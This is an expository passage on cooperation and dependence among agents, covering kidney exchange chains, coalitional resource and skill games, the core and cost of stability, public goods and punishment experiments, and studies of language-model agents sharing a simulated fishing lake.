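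Longer loops are harder for hospitals to coordinate because each additional pair adds a donor operation and a transplant. The *European Guideline for the Management of Kidney Transplant Patients With HLA Antibodies* explains that patients with blood type O, or with antibodies against many possible donors, can rarely find a match in a closed loop. In Columbia Surgery's *The Art of Matching Kidneys Is Saving More Lives* (2019), the surgeon Lloyd Ratner prefers exchanges with fewer patients. Of the 78 loops that the National Kidney Registry, an American exchange programme, arranged between 2008 and May 2016, 60 had only two transplants and the longest had five.

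A donor with no particular patient in mind can start a *chain* instead. The first patient receives this donor's kidney, that patient's own donor gives to a second patient, and so on. The last donor may give to someone on the general waiting list, so the chain doesn't have to return to its starting point. The longest chain at the registry produced 35 transplants.

A chain also makes a broken promise less harmful. If hospitals carried out a loop one operation at a time, the first donor would give a kidney before their own patient had received one. If the last donor then backed out, the first donor's patient would have no kidney and no donor to offer in another exchange. In a chain that runs in order, every patient receives a kidney before their donor gives one. If a donor backs out, the next patient doesn't get the expected kidney but still has a donor to offer. In the terms of the favour game,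 the pair let down loses 0 instead of 1. Donors are no less tempted to back out, however, because their own patients already have kidneys.

Earlier researchers had feared that many donors would withdraw once their own patients had received kidneys. In a 2009 simulation, Gentry and colleagues assumed that 5 percent of waiting donors would withdraw each month, which broke about a third of the simulated chains. Cowan and colleagues found much lower rates when they examined all 344 chains and 78 loops at the registry, which together produced 1,748 transplants. Twenty chains and one loop broke, mostly because of medical problems or surgeons declining a kidney. Only six chains broke because a donor chose not to proceed. Of the registry's 407 "bridge donors", who give more than a day after their own patient has received a kidney, about 1.5 percent withdrew.

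Five of the six withdrawals date from 2008 and 2009, when about one in eight of the registry's 38 bridge donors withdrew. Only one of the 369 bridge donors from 2010 onwards did so. One of the early withdrawals followed a long wait with many failed attempts to find a match, so later donors may have kept their word partly because the registry made less use of long waits. The number of bridge donors per chain fell from 3.2 in 2009 to 0.7 in 2015.

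These donors are also a poor test of what self-interested strangers would do, because they had volunteered for surgery to help someone they cared about and had passed psychiatric and medical examinations. When a broken chain leaves a patient without a donor, the registry gives priority to building a new chain that ends with that patient, even if a different chain would produce more transplants. Every patient affected by a broken chain later received a kidney.

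Far more exchanges fail before the operations begin than after. In 2016 the registry made about 3,500 match offers, which led to 399 transplants. In Britain, 72 percent of the transplants identified in the national exchange scheme go ahead, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Annual Report on Living Donor Kidney Transplantation 2024/25*. The other 28 percent may have fallen through for many reasons besides donors breaking their promises.

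### Paying instead of closing the cycle

Almost every country forbids the sale of kidneys, so hospitals have to find loops or wait for an unpaired donor. Most other exchanges can use money. In the ring where A can help only B, B only C and C only A, suppose each agent pays its helper 2. Each buyer gets a favour worth 3 for 2, and each seller gets 2 for a favour that costs 1, so both gain 1 from each trade. After all three trades, every agent has paid out as much as it took in and is 2 better off, the same as if all three had helped each other directly.

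Barter requires what economists call a *double coincidence of wants*, meaning that each side must want what the other has. Money removes this requirement. A only needs to find a buyer for its own help and a seller of the help it wants. The buyer and seller don't have to know each other, the trades can happen months apart, and nobody has to discover the ring. Any price between 1 and 3 leaves both sides of a trade better off.

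Money can also help where no cycle exists. Bruno and Clara refused to typeset Ana's paper because she could do nothing for them. If she could pay Bruno, he would only need to want something that someone else sells. Ana could earn the money by reviewing a programming paper for a researcher Bruno has never met.

Bruno accepts the payment only if he expects others to accept it from him later. He and Ana still have to decide whether she pays before or after he typesets the paper, and whoever goes first can be cheated. But a broken promise elsewhere in the ring no longer undoes their trade. If Ana has no savings and no skill that anyone will pay for, her dependence on Bruno is still one-sided.

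## Pooling resources and skills in coalitions

Agents can pool their resources as well as trade them, as when several firms combine their computers and records for a set of projects. A *coalition* is a group of agents that commit to using their resources or skills jointly. Theorists who study coalitions usually assume that members keep this commitment, whereas a kidney donor might back out halfway. They ask which groups have enough between them to satisfy every member, and whether some members would do better in a different group.

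### Coalitional resource games

Wooldridge and Dunne (2006), in *On the computational complexity of coalitional resource games*, studied a model in which what a group can do depends only on what its members own. A *coalitional resource game* consists of:

- a set of agents, each with one or more goals, any one of which would satisfy it;
- the amount of each resource that each agent holds, called its *endowment*;
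- the amount of each resource that each goal requires.

A coalition *C* adds up its members' endowments. It succeeds if it can find a set of goals *H* that includes at least one goal of every member and that it can afford:

total of resource *r* required by the goals in *H* ≤ total of *r* held by *C*, for every resource *r*

Suppose firm A has 3 units of computing time and no data, firm B has 3 units of data and no computing time, and firm C has 2 units of computing time and 1 of data. Each firm has one project. A's and C's projects each need 2 units of computing time and 1 of data, and B's needs 1 of computing time and 2 of data. The table lists computing time first.

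| Coalition | Holds | Needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 0 | 2, 1 | Fails, 1 data short |
| B | 0, 3 | 1, 2 | Fails, 1 computing short |
| C | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | Succeeds |
| A and B | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | Succeeds |
| A and C | 5, 1 | 4, 2 | Fails, 1 data short |
| B and C | 2, 4 | 3, 3 | Fails, 1 computing short |
| A, B and C | 5, 4 | 5, 4 | Succeeds |

In the table, every successful coalition that includes A or B includes both. They need each other for different projects, so their dependence is reciprocal. C needs nobody, and A and B don't need C because they succeed without it.

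C has the one unit of data that A lacks, but needs it for its own project. A list of possible helpers would include C, but the model rules it out as A's only partner because it counts what each agent needs as well as what it has. A coalition can also fail when it gains a member, because each newcomer brings both resources and a project that uses them. C succeeds alone, fails with A, and succeeds again once B joins.

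Cooperation is easier in the exchange between A and B than in the favour game. A has one unit of computing time that its project cannot use, and B has one spare unit of data. Neither firm loses anything by swapping, so neither has a reason to hold back. If A could sell its spare computing time to somebody else, it would lose that income by giving the time to B, and A would again do best by taking the data and keeping the computing time. Wooldridge and Dunne's basic model does not capture this difference, because its agents are either satisfied or not.

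The model also assumes that a project uses up the resources it needs, but firms can copy data. If C could copy its unit of data for A, A and C would succeed together. A would then no longer need B, but B would still need A's computing time, since B and C together have only 2 of the 3 units their projects require.

Members of a coalition can also share a goal. In *Parameterized Complexity of Problems in Coalitional Resource Games*, Chitnis, Hajiaghayi and Liaghat (2018) count a goal's requirements only once, however many members it satisfies. If A and C both wanted the same flood map, C could make it alone, and A would have it without giving up any computing time.

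### Skills that last and resources that change form

Unlike computing time, a skill is not used up when an agent uses it. In *Coalitional Skill Games*, Bachrach and Rosenschein (2008) give each agent a set of skills and each task a set of required skills. A coalition can do a task if its members together have every required skill. Its earnings depend only on which tasks it can do. In the simplest versions, it earns either a fixed amount for each task or a prize for completing enough of them.

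In Sichman's laboratory, Ana can write about multi-agent systems and Davi can typeset, so together they can produce her paper. In a skill game, they could also produce ten such papers. A new member can only add skills, so a coalition never becomes less capable by growing. However, the model leaves out time, so it doesn't account for whether Davi would be willing to typeset all ten papers.

Agents often have to turn the resources they have into ones they can use. *Rich Coalitional Resource Games* (Troquard, 2018) extends Wooldridge and Dunne's model to cover this, and illustrates the extension with an example about breakfast. Player 1 wants bacon, has an egg, and can make one egg into an omelette. Player 2 has bacon and would be happy with either bacon or an egg. Player 3 wants an omelette and has an egg.

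Player 2 can eat the bacon and needs nobody else. If Players 1 and 2 form a coalition, Player 2 gives Player 1 the bacon and takes the egg. If Player 3 also joins, Player 1 makes Player 3's egg into an omelette, and all three are satisfied. Players 1 and 3 cannot manage without Player 2 because neither has bacon.

Troquard represents these resources and abilities in *linear logic*, where drawing a conclusion uses up its premises. In ordinary logic, a premise can be used any number of times. In linear logic, one dollar does not entail two dollars, and the formula "egg ⊸ omelette" stands for the ability to exchange one egg for one omelette, once. A coalition succeeds if its members' resources and abilities together entail a goal for each member. A proof of this entailment can also serve as a plan, since it shows which resources each step uses. Troquard hopes that programs will eventually derive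 such plans automatically.

A coalition is successful in this sense if it could satisfy everyone, but some members may have no reason to join it. Player 2, for example, is as happy with the egg as with the bacon. Helping Player 1 would leave Player 2 no better or worse off, so the model cannot predict whether Player 2 will help.

### Outcomes that no group would leave

The core, which Grossi and Turrini used to test exchanges, also applies to coalitions. In the three-firm example, any outcome in which all three firms complete their projects is in the core, because no group could leave and make all its members better off. An outcome in which only C completes its project is not in the core, because A and B could do better by leaving and pooling what they have.

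Dunne, Kraus and colleagues (2010), in *Solving coalitional resource games*, describe these as games with *non-transferable utility*, meaning that agents cannot pass their gains to one another. When a coalition earns money, its members also have to divide it. Let *v*(*C*) be what a coalition *C* can earn by itself, and let *pᵢ* be what agent *i* receives. If all the agents work together, a division of their earnings is in the core when

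- the shares add up to what all the agents earn together, and
- for every coalition *C*, the shares of its members add up to at least *v*(*C*).

If some coalition's shares added up to less than *v*(*C*), its members could leave, earn *v*(*C*), and each take more than before.

Suppose Ana's paper would win a prize of €1,000 and nobody involved cares about anything else. Only Ana can write it, but any of Bruno, Clara and Davi can typeset it. Ana offers Bruno €200 for the typesetting. Clara, who would otherwise get nothing, offers to do it for €100, which leaves Ana and Clara better off. Davi can then undercut Clara. The only division in the core gives Ana the whole €1,000. If typesetting took effort worth €50, the typesetter would receive €50 and be no better off than before.

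This follows from a general rule about agents with a *veto*, meaning agents without whom no coalition can win the prize. *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games* (Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues, 2009) cites the well-known result that, in single-prize games where adding members never makes a winning coalition lose, the core contains exactly the divisions that give everything to the agents with a veto. If no agent has a veto, the core is empty.

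The definitions of dependence from Sichman and Demazeau and from d'Inverno and Luck ignore how easily Ana can replace a typesetter. The rule corrects this weakness, and the core shows how little power the typesetters have over her. If Clara and Davi left, Bruno would also have a veto, and the core would contain every division between him and Ana, including those that give everything to one of them. They could choose among these divisions by bargaining or by using a fairness rule such as the Shapley value.

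The result depends on Ana being able to deal with the typesetters one at a time. If the three agreed never to undercut one another, they would be as indispensable as she is. The core does not account for such an agreement, because it depends only on what a group could earn by leaving, and the typesetters can earn nothing without Ana.

### Paying a group to stay together

Suppose any two of three laboratories could do the work for a €1,000 grant. Laboratories A and B agree to take €500 each, leaving C with nothing. C can then offer A €600 and keep €400. B, now left out, can offer C €500. Whatever the three agree to, two of them can do better by leaving, so the core is empty.

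Somebody who wants all three to work together could pay them to stay. Bachrach and colleagues define the *cost of stability* as the smallest such subsidy that makes the core non-empty. The sponsor pays only if nobody leaves. To find the amount here, note that each pair could earn €1,000 alone, so each pair must receive at least that much:

*p*(A) + *p*(B) ≥ 1,000

*p*(A) + *p*(C) ≥ 1,000

*p*(B) + *p*(C) ≥ 1,000

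Each laboratory appears twice, so adding the three lines gives 2[*p*(A) + *p*(B) + *p*(C)] ≥ 3,000. The laboratories must therefore receive at least €1,500 in total. The grant covers €1,000, so the sponsor has to add €500. Each laboratory then gets €500, and no two of them can do better without the third.

More generally, if any *k* of *n* identical agents can win a prize worth *V*, the cost of stability is *V*(*n*/*k* − 1). The subsidy needed to keep all the agents together is zero if winning takes all of them, and it grows as *k* falls. With ten agents, it is a ninth of the prize if any nine are enough, and two-thirds if any six are.

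The subsidy can be far larger than what the agents produce. Bachrach and colleagues proved that, in games where separate groups never lose by merging, the subsidy for *n* agents is at most √*n* − 1 times what they all earn together, which is nine times their earnings for 100 agents. Some games come close to this limit when *n* is large. A sponsor would need a strong reason of its own to pay so much, and might prefer to let the agents work in smaller groups.

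Calculating the subsidy can also be difficult. The calculation above had one condition for each pair, but in general there is one for every possible coalition, and 30 agents can form more than a billion of them. Bachrach and colleagues studied this for *weighted voting games*, in which each agent has a weight and a coalition wins if its total weight reaches a threshold. They showed that finding the exact subsidy is hard when the weights can be very large, but they also found a fast method that gets as close to the exact amount as the sponsor wants.

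### How hard it is to find the right partners

Computer scientists measure the difficulty of such questions by how fast the work grows as the game gets larger. Many of these questions are *NP-complete*, which means that a program can quickly check a proposed answer, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would also give a fast method for all of them. A question is *co-NP-complete* if the same is true of finding a counterexample.

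| Question | Type of game | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Can this coalition satisfy all its members? | Resource game | NP-complete |
| Does every way for this coalition to succeed use this resource? | Resource game | co-NP-complete |
| How much can this coalition earn? | Skill game | Quick |
| Does this agent have a veto? | Skill game | Quick |
| Is this agent useless to every coalition? | Skill game with a minimum number of tasks | co-NP-complete |

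Wooldridge and Dunne present the results for resource games in *On the Representation and Complexity of Cooperative Games*. Bachrach and Rosenschein present those for skill games, focusing on games that can be described briefly. In a skill game, a program can work out what a coalition can do by combining its members' lists of skills. To test whether Ana has a veto, the program removes her and checks whether everyone else together can still earn anything.

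In a resource game, a coalition must meet its members' goals from one shared stock. Each of the three firms had only one project, so checking a coalition took only simple addition. If ten agents each have five goals that would satisfy them, there are 5¹⁰, or almost 10 million, ways to choose one goal for each, and the stock may be enough for only some of these choices. When agents can also transform resources, checking whether a coalition can satisfy all its members is hard even if each has only one goal. Troquard shows that this problem is NP-complete in a basic version of his model that lets agents discard what they do not use, and, as far as anyone knows, harder still if the resources can include choices such as "fish or meat".

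Chitnis and colleagues asked which features of a resource game cause the difficulty. A program can check a given coalition quickly if there are few possible goals, or if there are few agents and few resource types. Few resource types alone are not enough. They also corrected an earlier claim that having few goals makes it easy to find out whether any coalition of a given size succeeds. This remains hard even if the number of goals is small and fixed. An agent may therefore be able to check a group that somebody proposes, but have no quick way to find such a group itself.

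In October 2026, a model from OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many results about hard problems assume. The hypothesis stated that, for some constant *c* above zero, every method for solving 3-SAT takes time that grows at least as fast as 2^(*cn*). 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to *n* variables makes a certain kind of logical formula true. The hardness results described here still hold because they compare one problem with another and don't rely on the hypothesis.

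The refutation does remove one reason for thinking that the search for a suitable set of goals cannot be improved much. Chitnis and colleagues note that a program can check a coalition by trying at most about |*G*|^|*C*| combinations, where |*G*| is the number of goals and |*C*| the number of members. They proved the problem hard by comparing it with finding *k* points in a network with no links between them, which is equivalent to swapping the network's links and gaps and finding *k* points that are all linked to one another. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the hypothesis implied that trying all groups of *k* points was essentially the best method for that task. Even without the hypothesis, it could still be the best method.

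The new algorithm will not help agents find partners in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to trying every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer can store.

These results describe the worst case, and agents can often use a simpler search. DEPINT searches only for coalitions of two. Among 1,000 agents there are 499,500 pairs, which a program can check easily, but about 10³⁰¹ possible coalitions. However, agents who look only at pairs will miss exchanges that need a ring of three or more. The difficulty of searching for larger coalitions may also keep an unstable coalition together, since the members who would gain by leaving must first find one another.

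### Three power plants

Many projects can be partly finished, and agents usually care what their contributions cost. *Resource Task Games* (Newman, Gerding and colleagues, 2025) models both. It replaces goals with tasks, each with an output that depends on the total resources the agents put into it. An agent's utility is the value it places on the outputs of all the tasks, minus the cost of its contribution.

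Their example has three power plants that can supply 40, 60 and 100 gigawatt-hours (GWh). An energy company buys up to 100 GWh at a time and pays 1 for each. To encourage joint sales, it pays every plant in a coalition for the coalition's whole output, as if that plant had supplied all of it. Supplying a GWh costs a plant 1. If plant *i* supplies *xᵢ* and all three work together, its utility is

*uᵢ* = min(100, *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃) − *xᵢ*

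A plant working alone gains nothing because its costs equal its revenue. In a coalition that supplies at most 100 GWh, each plant gains 1 for every GWh the others supply.

Agents that consider leaving a coalition have to guess what the others will do afterwards, and Newman and colleagues assume that these agents expect the worst. Suppose plants 1 and 2 form a coalition and supply 40 and 20 GWh. The worst plant 3 could do for them is supply nothing, so the model gives them utilities of 20 and 40, even if plant 3 supplies 60 GWh of its own. This caution makes leaving look less attractive, so fewer groups want to leave the coalition of all agents. It also means that agents never lose by merging two coalitions and keeping their contributions the same. To check whether a stable outcome exists, one therefore needs to consider only outcomes in which everyone belongs to one coalition.

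Even so, checking whether an outcome is in the core is probably harder than an NP-complete problem. A program has to look for a group that would leave and also work out the worst that everyone else could do to that group.

A large game may be easier to handle in parts. Newman and colleagues draw a *dependency graph*, with an arrow from agent *i* to agent *j* if anything *j* does with its resources could change *i*'s utility. This dependence is broader than needing help, because *j* might also harm *i*. A set of agents forms a separate part if no arrow leads out of it. A single game with 30 agents has over a billion groups that might leave, but if the agents fall into three unconnected parts of ten, each part has only 1,023 such groups, or 3,069 in all.

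Parts can also overlap. Suppose a farm and an airline both use forecasts from a weather service, and neither customer affects the other or the service. The service then belongs to two parts, one with the farm and one with the airline. Stable outcomes for the two parts combine into a stable outcome for the whole game if the service does the same thing in both. If either part has no stable outcome, the whole game has none.

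Some coalitions can split even when the graph does not. C's data could help A, so the graph has an arrow from A to C. But once A and B have pooled enough for both their projects, nothing C does affects them, and C can complete its own project alone. The three can then split into A with B, and C by itself, without leaving anyone worse off.

The power plants cannot split up in this way until they have chosen what to supply, because each plant's output can affect the others' payments. The table shows five ways they could work together.

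| Supplied by plants 1, 2, 3 (GWh) | Utilities | In the core? |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | No |
| 40, 50, 50 | 60, 50, 50 | No |
| 30, 30, 40 | 70, 70, 60 | Yes |
| 40, 60, 0 | 60, 40, 100 | Yes |
| 0, 0, 100 | 100, 100, 0 | Yes |

When all three work together, the core contains every outcome in which they supply exactly 100 GWh. If they supply more, they can all cut back and save money without lowering their payments. If they fall short by *d* and each has the capacity to supply another *d*/3, doing so raises every plant's payment by *d* and its costs by *d*/3. Each plant gains 2*d*/3, not *d*/2 as Newman and colleagues state.

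In the last row of the table, plant 3 supplies all the power and gains nothing, while plants 1 and 2 supply none and gain 100 each. This outcome is in the core because no group can improve on it for all its members. Plants 1 and 2 already have the highest utility they could get, so neither would join a group to leave. Plant 3 could leave by itself, but it would still gain nothing. The core ensures that the plants fill the order, but it doesn't determine which plants supply the power.

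Newman and colleagues call this behaviour "freeloading". They point out that one version of the skill game, the *hedonic skill game*, prevents it by making each agent's share depend on how many tasks it contributed skills to. This rule requires someone to observe who contributed what.

Free-riding is usually a worse problem than in this example, where a plant that supplies one more GWh earns back exactly what it spends. If each GWh cost 1.2 to supply, plant 3 would lose 20 by supplying everything, so it would leave, and that outcome would no longer be in the core. But the core would still include an outcome in which plant 3 supplies 80 GWh and gains 4, plant 1 supplies 20 and gains 76, and plant 2 supplies nothing and gains 100. The plants would also depend much more on their commitment to one another. Without it, each would gain a net 0.2 for every GWh it held back, whatever the others did,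 so all three would supply nothing.

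## Free-riding on shared goods, and how groups limit it

Like the three power plants, the members of many groups gain by holding back, but often no binding commitment stops them. For example, a flood wall protects every house in a village, including those of people who did no work on it. Economists call something a *public good* if a group cannot stop its members from using it and one member's use leaves no less for the rest. An agent that uses such a good without helping to provide it is *free-riding*.

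### Why everyone keeps their units

In the *public goods game*, each agent decides how much to put into a shared project. Suppose four agents have 10 units each. The project doubles whatever they put in and pays it out in equal parts to all four, including those who gave nothing. If agent *i* gives *gᵢ* units, its payoff is

10 − *gᵢ* + 2(*g*₁ + *g*₂ + *g*₃ + *g*₄)/4

The table shows the payoffs when each agent gives either everything or nothing.

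| Number who give | Payoff for giving | Payoff for keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | – |
| 3 | 15 | 25 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 1 | 5 | 15 |
| 0 | – | 10 |

An agent gets back 2/4 of each unit it gives, so it loses half a unit each time. This loss is the same whatever the others do, because their gifts add to its payoff separately. If the other three give everything, an agent gets 20 by giving everything too and 25 by keeping its units. If they give nothing, it gets 5 by giving everything and 10 by keeping its units. Keeping everything is therefore a *dominant* choice, meaning that it is best whatever the others choose. The only equilibrium is the bottom row, although all four agents would prefer the top row.

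An agent that gives all 10 units ends up 5 worse off and makes each of the other three 5 better off, or 15 in total. The ratio is the same as in the favour game, where an agent gives up 1 to provide a benefit of 3, but the benefit now goes to several agents. This makes free-riding harder to respond to. In the favour game, if B stops helping A, A can stop helping B. In the public goods game, an agent that stops giving because of one free-rider also reduces what everyone who gave receives, and they may then stop as well.

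With *n* agents and a multiplier *r*, an agent gets back *r*/*n* for each unit it gives. The game is a social dilemma whenever *r* is between 1 and *n*. If the multiplier stays at 2 while the group grows from 4 to 64 agents, the return per unit falls from 1/2 to 1/32, so an agent in the larger group loses almost all of what it gives.

### When every contribution is needed

Suppose four farms on an island each build one stretch of a dyke. The sea comes in at the lowest stretch, so extra height elsewhere is wasted. Economists call this a *weakest-link* good. To model it, we can keep the same four agents and change only what the project pays, so that each agent gets twice the smallest gift:

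10 − *gᵢ* + 2 × (smallest gift)

If all four give 10 units, each gets 10 − 10 + 20 = 20. An agent that gives one unit less saves 1 but loses 2, because its own gift is now the smallest. Full giving is therefore an equilibrium. If the other three give nothing, the smallest gift is zero, and the fourth agent loses anything it gives. Giving nothing is therefore also an equilibrium, as is every level in between at which all four give the same amount.

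Nobody can free-ride in this game, since an agent that holds back spoils the project for itself as well, but each agent has to trust the others to give. Suppose an agent can give either 10 units or nothing. If it gives 10, it gets 20 if all three others do the same, but 0 if even one of them gives nothing. If it gives nothing, it is certain of 10. Giving is therefore better only when the chance that all three others will give is more than one half. If each of them decides independently, each has to be about 79 percent likely to give, or about 99 percent likely in a group of 64. A large group can therefore fail to build its dyke even if nobody in it wants to free-ride.

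The two-agent version is usually called the *stag hunt*, after a story in Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can catch a hare alone. A hunter who waits for the stag while the other chases a hare catches nothing. Ana and Davi's joint paper had the same structure.

Talking helps more with a weakest-link good than in the public goods game, where an agent gains by promising a gift and then keeping its units. An agent that gives nothing to a weakest-link good gets 10 whatever the others do, so it has no reason to deceive them. An agent that convinces the others it will give everything, and expects them to do the same, does best by keeping its word.

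Many shared goods need some contributions but not all of them. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, use a game in which each agent can keep or give up 1 unit, and everyone gets 2 if at least half the group gives. If exactly two agents in a group of four give, each giver ends up with 2 and would have only 1 by withdrawing. The other two end up with 3 each and have no reason to give. This is an equilibrium, but so is the outcome in which nobody gives, because a lone giver would lose its unit without reaching the threshold. The agents need to trust one another and also to settle who will give, since each would rather someone else did.

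### Sharing a lake

A *common-pool resource* is one that many agents can use and that each agent's use reduces. Fish in a lake are an example, unlike a flood wall, because a fish that one boat catches is no longer there for the others. If the resource regrows, how much will be available later depends on how much the agents leave behind.

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes five fishers who share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. At the end of each month, the remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If each fisher takes 10 tons a month, 50 remain and the lake is full again the next month, so each catches 120 tons in a year. If each takes 20 tons in the first month, the lake is empty from then on.

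Now suppose one fisher takes 20 tons and the others take 10 each. Only 40 tons remain, which grow to 80. To fill the lake again, the five can take only 30 tons the next month instead of 50, or 6 each instead of 10. Over the two months, the greedy fisher has gained 10 tons and lost 4, a net gain of 6, while the other four have lost 4 tons each, or 16 in total.

A ton of fish left in the lake is thus a contribution to a public good. It becomes two tons, which five fishers share equally, so the one who left it gets back only 0.4 of a ton. A sole owner would get back both tons, and so would leave the fish in the lake. The doubling applies only to the first 50 tons left, since the lake can't hold more than 100. But the fishers meet again next month, and each can base how much it takes on what the others did, which may change how much it is in their interest to take.

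### Rules that users make for themselves

In 1968 the biologist Garrett Hardin argued that people who share a pasture will ruin it, which he called the tragedy of the commons. Many readers concluded that such resources need private owners or state control. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that this view was too pessimistic. She compared communities that had managed pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation water for long periods, sometimes centuries, with others whose arrangements had failed.

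The arrangements that lasted differed in detail but shared several features. It was clear who could use the resource. The rules suited local conditions, and most of the people who had to follow them could take part in changing them. The people who checked compliance were users themselves or answered to the users. Penalties were small for a first offence and larger for repeated or serious ones. People had a cheap way to settle disputes, and the government let them organise themselves. Large systems often had several layers, with small groups running the local parts.

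One of Ostrom's cases was the Swiss village of Törbel, where a regulation of 1517 allowed each villager to send only as many cows to the summer pasture as he could feed through the winter. The rule was easy to check, and it tied the number of cows to each villager's supply of winter feed, which he could not quickly increase. A local official fined people who sent too many cows, and he kept half of each fine.

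It is hard to tell from field cases like these which rule limited free-riding, because the communities also differed in wealth, size and history. In the laboratory, experimenters can add one rule at a time. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner did this in 1992 with a common-pool game in which players could pay to punish one another. The same people played together for several rounds without knowing in advance how many, so someone who paid to punish might earn the money back later if behaviour improved.

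### Paying to punish

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) tested whether people would punish free-riders even when doing so was unprofitable. They had 112 students in Zurich play in groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens per period. Each token a student contributed paid each of the four members 0.4 tokens, including the contributor, so contributing a token cost the student 0.6 tokens and earned the other three 1.2 in total.

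The students played ten periods of this game and ten of a version with a second step. In that step, they saw what each member had given and could buy up to ten punishment points against each of the others. Each point took away 10 percent of the target's earnings from the first step. One point cost the buyer 1 token, three cost 4, and ten cost 30. Some groups stayed together, while others changed members at random every period. Even in the fixed groups, the screen listed members in a random order each period, so nobody could track one person's behaviour.

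If all the students had cared only about money and expected the same of the others, the second step would have made no difference. Nobody would pay to punish in the last period, because no later periods would remain in which to earn the money back. Without a credible threat of punishment, nobody would contribute in that period either. The same reasoning would then apply to each earlier period, back to the first.

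The table shows the average gift, out of 20 tokens.

| Groups | Punishment | All ten periods | Last period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change every period | No | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Change every period | Yes | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| Stay together | No | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| Stay together | Yes | 17.0 | 18.2 |

In the last period of the fixed groups, 53 percent of students gave nothing when they could not punish, while 82.5 percent gave everything when they could punish.

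Free-riding was no longer profitable because students punished it heavily. In fixed groups, students who gave 14 to 20 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average. Suppose three members give all their tokens and the fourth gives none. The free-rider earns 44 tokens in the first step, compared with 32 for giving everything, but seven punishment points cut the 44 to about 13. Students seem to have understood this. In fixed groups, when students who had given less than everything were punished, they gave more in the next period in 89 percent of cases, by 4.6 tokens on average.

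Punishment also reduces the earnings of both the target and the punisher. At first, groups that could punish earned less than they did without punishment. Fixed groups earned more with punishment from the fourth period onwards, and about 20 percent more by the last period. Groups whose members changed earned more with punishment only in the last two periods. A group that meets only a few times may therefore contribute more with punishment but earn less overall.

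Some students even punished people who had given more than average. In a questionnaire, their reasons included revenge for earlier punishment. Students didn't know who had punished them, so they could easily retaliate against the wrong person.

### Who pays for punishment

Punishing free-riders is itself a shared good. In the game with 10 units each, suppose A could spend 6 units on a punishment that would make D give all its units in the next round. D's gift would bring A, B and C 5 units each. Together they would gain 15 for a cost of 6, but A would pay the full cost and lose 1. If the punishment cost only 3, A would gain 2 by paying for it, but 5 if B paid instead. Each of the three wants D punished but would rather someone else did it, which is known as a *second-order* free-rider problem.

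In a 1999 working paper, Fehr and Gächter suggest that anger solves part of the problem, since cooperators greatly dislike being exploited. They cite a model by Fehr and Schmidt in which even a minority of fair-minded people can enforce full cooperation if they can punish. Without punishment, a selfish minority can make cooperation collapse, because the others can respond only by no longer giving.

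Enforcement also takes fewer resources as it succeeds. If everyone believes a threat, maintaining it takes no resources, whereas a promised reward has to be given every time someone earns it. Törbel avoided much of the problem of getting someone to enforce the rules by letting the official keep half of the fines, which gave him a personal reason to do the job. This also gave him a reason to find offences, so the villagers needed some control over him. Groups can also write the penalty into a contract, so that no member has to decide afterwards whether to take on the burden of imposing it.

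### Language models at the lake

The lake of 100 tons comes from GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues built to test language models. Five agents, all running the same model, decide privately how much to catch, learn what the others caught, and then talk. The simulation runs up to twelve months but ends early if fewer than 5 tons are left. Two other settings, a pasture and a polluted river, use the same arithmetic.

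Most of the models that Piatti and colleagues tested in 2024 failed, and only the largest and most capable ever kept the resource going for all twelve months. GPT-4o did so in 53.3 percent of runs, Claude 3 Opus in 46.7 percent, GPT-4-turbo in 40 percent, Qwen-110B in 20 percent and GPT-4 in 6.7 percent. GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and Sonnet, Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral, Mixtral and Qwen-72B never did.

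Not all of this was free-riding, because many of the models probably did not work out how much the lake could bear. When Piatti and colleagues asked them how much to take without any group discussion, none chose a sustainable amount more than 30 percent of the time. When the researchers then told each agent how much everyone could take before the resource would shrink, it lasted four months longer on average. They describe this as a form of moral reasoning, in which one asks what would happen if everybody did the same. But the message also gave the models the sustainable amount, so the experiment cannot show whether moral reasoning or the number itself made the resource last longer.

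Cooperation was also fragile. When a newcomer told to maximise its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents that had settled on a limit, the survival rate fell from 53.3 to 33.3 percent.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) had newer models fish a similar lake and let them pass binding laws, written as short programs, by majority vote. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano, Qwen 3.5 Flash and 122B, and Mistral Small 4 and Large 3. Each agent needed 7 units of fish per round and dropped out if it could not cover a shortage from its savings. When the lake could supply 50 units and the five agents needed 35, groups got through all twelve rounds without starvation in 52.5 percent of runs without laws and 75 percent with them. This result is encouraging but tentative, because the difference is no longer statistically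 significant after correcting for Rehm's six comparisons.

Laws hardly helped when the lake shrank until it could supply only 28 units, enough for four agents but not five, and only one run in 40 avoided starvation. Agents often proposed to expel someone but seldom voted for it. Across all conditions, laws whose preview named an agent to be removed made up 16.9 percent of proposals, and only 1.6 percent of those laws passed. Support depended heavily on the ballot's wording. When Rehm put one such law to the models repeatedly, 8 percent of votes were in favour if the preview named the agent to be removed, and 55 percent if the removal would happen later and the preview named nobody.

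Giving the group a treasury of 100 units, which covered the shortage of 7 units per round for 14 rounds, worked better than leaving it to choose a victim. Survival without starvation rose to 27.5 percent, and all five agents survived in ten of the eleven successful runs. The agents still had to pass a law to share out the treasury, but none had to give up its place to do so.

### Do models that reason free-ride more?

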